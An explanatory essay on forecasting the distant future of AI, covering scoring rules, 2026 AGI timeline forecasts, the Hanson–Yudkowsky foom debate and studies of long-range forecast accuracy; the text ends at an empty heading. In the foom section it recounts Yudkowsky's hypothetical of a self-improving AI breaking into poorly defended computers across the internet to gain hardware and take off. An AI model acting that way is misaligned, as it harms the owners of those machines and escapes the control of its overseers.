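# Why disagreements about the distant future of AI and whole-brain emulation are hard to settle

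## Track records and what they can settle

A long-range forecast is a forecast about events ten or more years ahead. In artificial intelligence (AI), such forecasts concern when, or whether, machines will match people across most intellectual work, and what will happen after that. Informed people have disagreed widely on these questions for decades. One well-known dispute, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, began in 2008 and is still unresolved. Outsiders deciding whom to believe will usually turn to track records, which are each person's past forecasts scored against what happened. Track records work for weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right, but they mostly fail for the distant future of AI, partly because long-range forecasts take ten or more years to score.

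Forecasts about AI usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters set the threshold differently. They also disagree about what comes next. AI might do the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Two people who agree on the date of AGI can still disagree about whether this loop would take weeks or decades. Present measurements cover narrower abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, said that this length doubled every seven months up to mid-2024 and every four months since, and warned that the tasks are clearly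 specified, the kind AI does best.

The other subject, whole-brain emulation, means making a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Hanson calls such a model an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. To do so, researchers would have to scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, work out which properties of those parts matter for behaviour, and run the model on a large enough computer. The idea is attractive because researchers would not need to understand how intelligence works, only how to copy the parts that produce it, so emulation could in principle arrive before AGI or long after it.

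### What makes a forecast scorable

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), asked how anyone would score this a year later, since Benaich doesn't define AGI. Benaich is more careful than most forecasters in that he scores his own predictions every year, and he rated the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. But "AGI 2027" has no agreed test and no stated probability, so readers cannot tell whether it is a confident forecast or a long shot.

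To be scorable, a forecast needs a precise question, a date, a probability, a way to check the outcome and a baseline to beat. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues apply a "clairvoyance test" to the question, which passes if someone who already knew the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Their forecasters estimated how likely each of several nations was to declare officially, within 5, 10 and 25 years, that it had nuclear weapons. A declaration counted only with evidence of at least one verifiable test explosion. Even then, people could argue over what made a country a formally declared nuclear power, so the researchers checked how much the scores changed under other readings. A criterion such as "matches people across most intellectual work" leaves far more room for argument than a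 nuclear test does.

The date matters because risk accumulates. If an event has probability *f* each year and the years are independent, its probability over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. People get 1% for the century if they average the yearly figures and 100% if they add them. A forecaster who calls AGI "unlikely any time soon" could mean almost any of these numbers.

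The obvious baseline is how often similar events have happened before. In an earlier project of Tetlock's, specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. A long list of correct predictions can therefore be very weak evidence of skill if anyone would have made them by assuming that things would go on as usual.

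### Scores, and how many questions they need

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.9², or 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, and it also gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe.

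A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% do occur. Discrimination is skill at giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose twenty of a hundred events will happen. A forecaster who gives each event 20% has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and averages 0.16. Another forecaster correctly identifies fifty events that will not happen, gives those 0%, and gives the other fifty 40%. She is just as well calibrated, but her average is better, at 0.12. Discrimination is sometimes easy. Tetlock and colleagues remark that it didn't take a genius to see that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely to build nuclear weapons than Ireland or Iceland.

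Suppose that Ann and Ben forecast similar, independent events whose true rate is 20%. Ann always says 20% and Ben always says 40%. Ben scores better when an event happens, with 0.36 against Ann's 0.64, and Ann scores better when it does not, with 0.04 against Ben's 0.16. Ann's expected average is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.20, a gap of 0.04 per question in her favour. On any single question, the difference is either 0.12 in her favour or 0.28 in his, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The standard error of the average gap after *n* questions is therefore 0.16/√*n*. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it reaches twice its standard error, which here would take 64 questions.

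It takes about 64 resolved questions to tell that Ann is a better forecaster than Ben, even though Ben overstates the risk by a factor of two. After ten questions, Ben is ahead about 12% of the time and tied with Ann another 20%. After 64, he is ahead about 2% of the time. Forecasters who disagree more strongly can be told apart with fewer questions. If Ben always said 80%, eight would be enough.

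All this assumes the questions are independent, and questions about AI seldom are. Fifty questions about AI test results in one year provide far less evidence than fifty independent questions would, because one unexpectedly good model shifts most of the answers together.

The fate of AI will provide only one outcome, perhaps decades from now, so even a perfectly scorable forecast of AGI written today would eventually give each forecaster just one score. Luck matters a lot on a single question. Ben, for example, beats Ann one time in five. Forecasters' records on other long-range questions might serve as a substitute, but researchers have properly scored very few forecasts of ten years or more.

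Even one outcome provides some evidence. The Bayes factor measures how much by comparing how probable the outcome was under each view. Ben thought each event twice as probable as Ann did, so when one happens, the Bayes factor is 2 in his favour. When one does not happen, the factor is 80/60, or about 1.3, in hers. To update on an outcome, a person takes their prior, the probability they gave a claim before seeing the evidence, converts it into odds and multiplies those odds by the Bayes factor. Someone who at first thought Ann nine times as likely as Ben to be right would still think her four and a half times as likely after one event happened.

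### Where the numbers come from

Without a series of past AGI outcomes to learn from, forecasters can take an outside view or an inside view. A forecaster taking the outside view picks a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and forecasts from how often or how fast things of that kind happened. The weak point of this method is the choice of class. AI may belong with electricity and the computer, which took decades to change the economy, or with something that has happened far less often.

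The inside view means forecasting from a model of how this case works. A recent example is from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI progress. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) started from the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. It assumed that the part of this factor above 1 doubles at a steady rate, and calculated when the factor would reach the level at which AI could do the engineers' job. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required factor of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. A doubling time of eight months gives the middle of 2029. The group's full model has many more parts, most of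 which also rest on somebody's judgment.

### How far apart forecasters stood in 2026

The slowest of the prominent forecasts comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for high measured accuracy on questions that mostly resolved within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of April and May 2026, in which the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. According to Lee, AGI here means AI that outdoes a professional in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it exists. An expert whose forecasts matched both medians exactly would put the chance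 of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, are much earlier, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. On 26 July 2026 the site listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The first question requires a single system to pass a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests. The second also requires it to assemble a complicated model car using a robot. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported that early in the year the site gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, which fits the forecast for the stricter question.

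The AI Futures Project is now at the other end of the range of forecasts. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than keep the best human team in the world with no AI. They also put the probability of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had defined this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

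That last milestone is close to the panel's definition of AGI and, apart from the panel's limit on cost, if anything harder to reach. Different definitions therefore cannot explain why one group gives something like even odds by the end of 2027 while the other's median falls more than twenty years later. Timing may explain a little of the gap, because the panel answered in the spring and the AI Futures Project was reacting to an estimate METR made in the autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself.

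The project's own dates have moved a lot in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, had gone from about 2030 to 2027. Frequent revision makes a track record harder to compile, because the score depends heavily on which month's forecast one picks. It is not a fault in a forecaster, though, and the reasons for these revisions are public.

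Other close observers did not fully agree with the group. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the November update, kept the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejected the extrapolations. He argued from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that the real research tasks AI can handle are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

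These forecasts include an early date, the end of 2027. Suppose one person gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving by then and another gives it 5%. If it arrives, the Bayes factor is 12 in favour of the first view. If it does not, the factor is 95/40, or about 2.4, in favour of the second, which would not change a convinced person's mind much. If the two forecasts were 60% and 45%, the outcome would hardly matter, because the factor would be about 1.4 at most. The result may also be hard to check, because it depends on what a company would rather do with its researchers, a hypothetical preference that outsiders may be unable to observe. And the forecast cannot be scored if AI companies slow down on purpose, though people would first have to agree on whether the slowdown was "substantial".

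## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about what happens after AI reaches some level of ability, and whether a single AI could then pull far ahead of everyone else before they had time to react. The forecasts of 2026 mostly concern when AI will reach such a level. Neither man claimed to know when that would be, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody, himself included, knew even the decade.

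Hanson and Yudkowsky held the debate on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. After a first exchange in June 2008, they argued through November and December, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Yudkowsky worked for what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at the time hoped to build a self-improving AI. The two debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate, along with two later posts by Hanson and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name also lists a 2014 post by Hanson and a 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

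"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise of one AI far above everything else. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades. "Local" means the rise happens inside one system while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics rejected the idea that the rise would be fast, whereas Hanson rejected the idea that it would be local.

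### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky began with optimisation, by which he meant hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car would almost never produce something that could travel, so a process that reliably produces cars must be doing a great deal of optimising. Natural selection and human thought both optimise in this sense. Yudkowsky took the power of a mind to be its ability to hit such targets, whether the target is a design or a future.

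Yudkowsky argued that for most of history, the optimiser and the thing it optimised were separate. Cats, for example, did not improve the natural selection that produced them. Sex was a rare exception, because it evolved and then changed how evolution worked. Human brains later produced science and technology, but the brain itself stayed much as it was. An AI that could redesign itself would end this separation, because each improvement would be to the system making the improvements.

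Yudkowsky used a bond to show why that matters. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total return after *t* years is *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the return grows in proportion to its present size. Then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). He argued that constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and that brains that stayed the same had improved technology roughly exponentially. If technology then improved the brains, he expected the curve to change shape again.

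Self-improvement can die out or accelerate. Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which each neutron releases *k* further neutrons on average. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9 more (*k* = 0.9), a single improvement leads to ten in all, counting the first, and then the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round of improvements is over a hundred times as large as the first. The programs of the time were well below the threshold of 1. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster once, perhaps by 50%, and then stops improving. EURISKO, an early program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules of thumb, but it made only a few useful changes before it stopped improving.

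Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve explosively. For it to grow at a pace people could follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. He also thought nobody could solve the equations for a real AI, so he made only a qualitative forecast.

How exact the law has to be depends on the model. Suppose that d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*a*, starting from *y* = 1. If *a* is 2, *y* becomes infinite at *t* = 1. If *a* is 1, growth is exponential, and *y* reaches about 22,000 at *t* = 10. If *a* is ½, then *y* = (1 + *t*/2)², which is only 36 at *t* = 10 but never stops growing. Any *a* between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes, so the law doesn't have to be exact in this simple model. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on his other claims about real AI. He said that research comes in jumps, which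 feedback would amplify, and that computers run so much faster than brains that even slowing growth might look sudden to people.

Yudkowsky offered human evolution as evidence that returns do not diminish too early. Human brains are about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large, yet people can do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Yudkowsky argued that if blind selection met no barrier on the way to human intelligence, an intelligent designer had no reason to expect one there. In 2013 he refined this reading, saying that the growth of hominid brains showed that larger brains had become increasingly worth having, presumably because their wiring had improved, and was not a direct measure of how intelligence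 scales with size. This evidence still comes from one lineage, and it stops at the human level, where the disputed part of the curve begins.

Yudkowsky saw self-improvement as only one of several routes to a sudden jump. An insight such as calculus makes many problems easier to solve, and he expected the largest jump when an AI understood AI theory well enough to do the work of its own designers. An AI could also gain a lot of hardware at once. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system.

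Yudkowsky based his argument for locality on the state of AI in 2008, when projects used very different designs. Two AIs that had each learned about apples would store that knowledge in different internal forms, so one could not simply transfer it to the other. Improvements to source code would be just as hard to trade, whereas an AI could apply them to itself at once. Yudkowsky allowed that very sophisticated AIs might overcome this barrier, but he thought the takeoff would probably have started by then. He also doubted that a market of specialised AIs would come first. An AI that could do biology research as well as a person would need most of the abilities that other human jobs require, much as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs.

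MIRI's *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013) traces the basic idea to I. J. Good's thesis of an "intelligence explosion". In the report it announced, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the idea more precise and asked what return an AI would get from investing its abilities in improving itself. As a research project, he proposed that each side write down its expected returns as curves, so that it could say which assumptions history had already shown to be false. In their 2008 posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky had both been free to fit the same history to their own theories. The report itself discussed disputes over how to read the evidence at length.

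### Hanson's argument

Hanson opened the main debate by imagining a company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He said that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. In human history, he said, no more than three such bursts had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

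The closest real case Hanson knew of a team improving its own tools was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In Hanson's view, Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on this plan. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson did not think a few more key ideas would have saved the project, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work was not recursive enough, because better software had helped the team but had not rebuilt their brains.

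Hanson expected minds to improve piece by piece, as cities do. A planner could in principle design a much better city from scratch, but the parts of a city depend on one another in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign them all at once. Hanson saw no sign of a theory of intelligence that would make minds vastly more efficient in one step, and he thought that being able to rewrite its own code would not give an AI the wisdom to do it well.

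Hanson had a similar view of knowledge. After EURISKO, Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter facts about the everyday world into a database by hand, because he had concluded that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they lacked knowledge. Hanson found this reasonable and admired the size of the database. If most of what makes a mind capable is content that somebody has to gather, a clever design change will not let one AI overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc knew almost nothing, because its entries were English words with no understanding behind them. At the Jane Street debate, he said that each passing year had falsified the project a little more. Hanson wrote afterward that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong sort, but he still expected the abilities of future machines to come mainly from content and computing power.

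Hanson also expected AI developers to share much of what they learned. He pointed out that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge, as cars did after the days of steam. Once developers settled on common designs, an improvement made in one place would be useful in others. He thought earlier transitions supported this. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas farming and industry left far more room for latecomers, mainly because information leaked to those who lacked it.

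Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. He reasoned that if changes to the optimiser matter most, the largest increases in growth should have come with changes such as natural selection, culture, writing and science. He listed five dramatic events in the early fossil record, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals, and found that perhaps two of them involved such a change. He also thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much.

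Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates. He gave the example of wolves that use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better. They may replace other wolves and still leave a smaller population, so counting wolves would miss the improvement. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect his concepts to, because otherwise he could not see how anyone could be confident in them. The wolf example is reasonable biology, but it also means the growth record can't be used to check Yudkowsky's theory, and he offered no other measurement that was as easy to make.

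Hanson held that people should test their concepts on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying them to the distant future. He trusted the economics of innovation because thousands of researchers had used it for decades. Yudkowsky asked how well that rule would have worked for observers before humans existed, who would have had to predict the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested by then. Hanson conceded that some of these observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. His rule protects against inventing theories to fit a favoured future, but people who follow it will sometimes miss something new.

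Hanson also gave emulation slightly better odds than hand-written AI of arriving first. Yudkowsky expected AI to win that race.

### What they agreed on

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and would transform the economy. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that he expected a break in history more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In 2008 Yudkowsky took him to be predicting an economy that doubled every month, a figure that came from Hanson's study of past growth. At that rate, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. An ordinary forecaster would call that an explosion, so Hanson's view does not support people who expect AI to change little.

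They also agreed on much of what decides whether one competitor can pull away from the rest. Hanson listed factors such as how easily rivals can copy each other, how many standards they share, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky at first objected to the word "unfriendly", which Hanson had used for a competitor that dominates the others. Yudkowsky used "friendly" to mean having benevolent goals, so a friendly AI could also be all-powerful. After Hanson changed the sentence, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and suggested more. They still disagreed about how the factors would apply to AI, especially how much an AI's ability to improve itself would add to its lead.

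### Five claims and their early tests

Speed is the hardest of the disputed claims to test in advance. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to make almost no progress until it crossed a threshold, and Hanson expected no local explosion at any point, so years of weak AI fit both views about equally well. But Yudkowsky did say what would count against him. His account would partly fail if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability with little help from the AI itself. It would fail much more badly if they went on to somewhat superhuman ability and the AI still gained no insight into its own workings and did not take off. He also ruled out an AI that improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopped. These outcomes are all observable, but only late in AI's development. Hanson would be surprised if a small project used its own tools to quickly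 overtake much larger competitors.

Loose wording can make such a test look easier than it is. In 2008 Yudkowsky reserved "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, and he complained when people stretched the term to cover farming or science. The term is now used more broadly, so an AI company could meet the definition by automating much of its research while its competitors kept pace. Hanson could accept that without giving up any of his arguments.

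Observers could gather more evidence about locality before the outcome was known. Yudkowsky pointed out that in 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI, and he said that anyone who expected this to change would have to argue for it. Hanson expected it to change as designs converged. Observers could therefore watch whether projects adopted common designs, whether they reused each other's trained systems, and how long a leader kept its lead. But easy copying between companies in ordinary times would not show that copying could keep up with an AI that improved itself in hours. Companies might also keep their best work secret, which would make gains local for reasons unrelated to how AIs store knowledge.

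Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether architecture or content would matter more to an AI's abilities. The natural test was whether hand-built collections of knowledge such as Cyc would beat general learning methods. Success for Cyc would have supported Hanson, and a simple program that learned many different skills with little human knowledge would have supported Yudkowsky. A simple learning program that needs an enormous amount of human writing doesn't clearly support either. Its design came from a few insights, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but its abilities depend on content that millions of people produced. Unless they had said beforehand which of these mattered, each could claim the program as evidence for his view.

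Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the relative importance of software and hardware. Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate". In his 2013 report, he expected better algorithms to matter more than additional hardware during an intelligence explosion. Hanson wrote after the Jane Street debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Someone could compare these views by recording how much of each advance came from new methods and how much from larger machines. A single working program would prove Yudkowsky's desktop claim, but no number of successes on giant computers could refute it, because there might always be a better design that no one has discovered.

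It seems simple to check whether AI or emulation arrives first, and progress on each gives some warning. If AI systems mastered one field after another while nobody could emulate even a small animal, that would favour Yudkowsky's expectation, but only slightly, because both men gave wide ranges of dates. It would also be little evidence for or against foom, since AI could arrive first and still spread through the economy as Hanson expected. In his guest posts, Shulman considered the possibility that emulation could itself lead to a sudden takeoff.

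A person could agree with Yudkowsky on some of these claims and with Hanson on others. A foom is a takeoff that is both fast and local, and the other three claims matter only as reasons to expect or doubt one. If hardware matters more than Yudkowsky thought, an AI would need more machines before it could take off, but it might still get them. Counting how many of the five claims each man got right would weight them all equally, although some hardly bear on the main question.

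### Later statements and the meaning of doom

Hanson restated his position in 2014, responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He had always found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and he accepted that they might greatly speed up economic growth. He rejected a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that goes, in a matter of weeks, from losing to a single human with ordinary tools to easily taking over the world. He called this degree of unevenness "implausibly extreme", which is a narrower objection than doubting AI risk in general or fast progress.

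In 2024 Hanson defended similar views in a debate with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Hanson said it was not at all crazy to think that people would still be doing some jobs better than machines in 2100. He tracked the share of jobs that AI could do more cheaply than people. Shapira tracked how many fields AI was entering and how well it performed in each, so he saw rapid progress where Hanson saw little change.

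Hanson's account of growth also bears on locality. He said that innovation consists of invention and diffusion, and that diffusion usually matters more. It is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole, because it depends on trade and on ideas from elsewhere. Shapira later objected that a single enormous AI would have no diffusion problem, since one part of it could pass an idea to another in under a millisecond. This answers the point about diffusion but not the one about invention, because the AI would also have to produce more new ideas than everyone outside it, or keep copying theirs.

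Yudkowsky has changed his position on some points but not on the main one. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he accepted that many of the interesting recent results had come from huge amounts of computing power, and said that the near future might well look the same. He attributed this to the limits of the researchers rather than the nature of the problem. He later called for international limits on large clusters of AI chips. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He had reached a similar conclusion in 2008, when he called the "easy, natural course" of AI development fatal.

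Commentators have put Hanson's probability of AI doom at under 1% and Yudkowsky's at over 99%. Others report that Hanson has given about a 30% chance that humans go extinct within a year of human-level AI. These figures are second-hand and are estimates of different things.

One person could hold both of the figures reported for Hanson. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 30% if human-level AI arrives, and the chance that it arrives in the next twenty years at 3%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of extinction from human-level AI within twenty years is then 0.9%. A forecaster who thinks AGI may be a century away can therefore truthfully give a low probability of extinction in the near future and a high one once AGI arrives. A probability of doom is hard to interpret unless it comes with the period it covers and the condition it assumes.

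A probability of doom also depends on what counts as doom. Yudkowsky described the future he thought Hanson expected, in which many AIs and their owners grow rich together and existing humans make up a shrinking part of the economy. Yudkowsky thought people would be in grave danger even in that future, because nobody could upgrade a biological brain to keep up. Hanson could regard the same future as a success if emulations of people, or other descendants of human civilisation, went on to flourish. Any probability Hanson gave for doom, whether 1% or 30%, might therefore exclude some futures that Yudkowsky would count as doom.

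Two people can also give the same number for different reasons. Someone who fears a takeover by one AI and someone who expects a competitive economy to squeeze humans out slowly might both say 30%, but agree on almost no preventive measures. A question that would bring out the 2008 disagreement has to be about the local explosion itself, for example how likely it is that a single project's AI goes from below human level to control of the world within a few weeks. Hanson's 2014 statement implies that he would give this a very low probability, whatever he thinks about extinction.

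## How accurate forecasts of ten years and more have been

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about events that might be decades away, and very few people have checked the accuracy of forecasts made that far ahead. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for studies that had done so. Open Philanthropy makes long-range forecasts when it decides what to fund, and he wanted to know how far to rely on them. Most of the arguments he had seen for or against the possibility of long-range forecasting relied on anecdotes about predictions that had succeeded or failed. He found a few systematic studies and commissioned one more, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

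### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser listed seven obstacles, beginning with vagueness. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess program might count, and so might a program that could only do well on IQ tests.

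Some old forecasts are clear enough to check. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. Nearly all of Muehlhauser's clear examples concern quantities that governments or scientists were already measuring. People forecasting a new technology seldom have such a quantity to name, because nobody has yet settled how to measure the technology.

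Forecasters can get around vagueness by naming judges. A question on Metaculus asked whether certain companies would have "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that their low-energy nuclear devices gave off substantial excess heat. The philosopher Huw Price and Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the foom debate, were to decide, and three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. Naming judges makes the forecast precise, but also makes it partly a forecast of what the judges will think. Over several decades, the judges may also become unwilling or unable to give a verdict.

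Even a forecast that seems clear can be hard to check. In 1980 it was predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The people who scored this forecast for Muehlhauser found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess from figures for other years. They also had to decide what counted as a city.

Past forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Muehlhauser also wanted to compare their accuracy with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the same time or a simple extrapolation of the trend, but one was rarely available.

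Random guessing can serve as the baseline when a question has a fixed list of answers, as in the tournaments behind Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. If a state's borders can stay the same, expand or contract, a random guesser will be right a third of the time. Fye and colleagues (2013) and Mullins (2018) also compared old technology forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find their baselines convincing. He gave no detailed reason, but one possible problem is that a prediction that some device will appear around 1995 comes with no list of alternatives, so the researcher has to invent one. Suppose a forecast counts as right if the device appears within five years of the predicted date. Someone guessing at random from a fifty-year range will be right about 20% of the time, and someone guessing from a twenty-year range about 50% of the time. The same forecaster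 could therefore look skilled or useless depending on which range the researcher chose.

Three obstacles remain. Most organisers of these exercises had no plan to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range exercises ever went back to score them. When one method beat another, it is hard to say why, because the organisers had usually not assigned forecasters to methods at random. Finally, the old questions may be unlike the ones people ask now.

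### Scoring *The Year 2000*

The best-known set of forecasts that researchers have scored is a list of 100 innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% had an average rating of 2 or better, which he counted as accurate. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and using nuclear explosives for mining. The experts agreed most about plainly worded predictions and least about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

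It is hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same innovations were. But Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, used the two men's own statements to infer how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. This might mean only that they thought most of the innovations fairly likely. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the items on the first list above 83%.

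If Kahn and Wiener gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their average Brier score was about 0.45. Giving each a 50% chance would have earned a better score, 0.25. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, but acknowledged that he might have misread their purpose, since they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

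Because Fye and colleagues had published their methods and data in unusual detail, Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up designed to assess long-range forecasts. Mullins registered the plan in advance and completed the study in 2018, treating every forecast as a claim that some event would first happen in about a certain year. This method counts a near miss as roughly right, but it works badly for forecasts that predict no event, such as one from 1983 that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not become a significant share of farms by 2000. Muehlhauser advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the results, though he thought other researchers might find a better way to score the same forecasts.

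### The case that the record is "fine"

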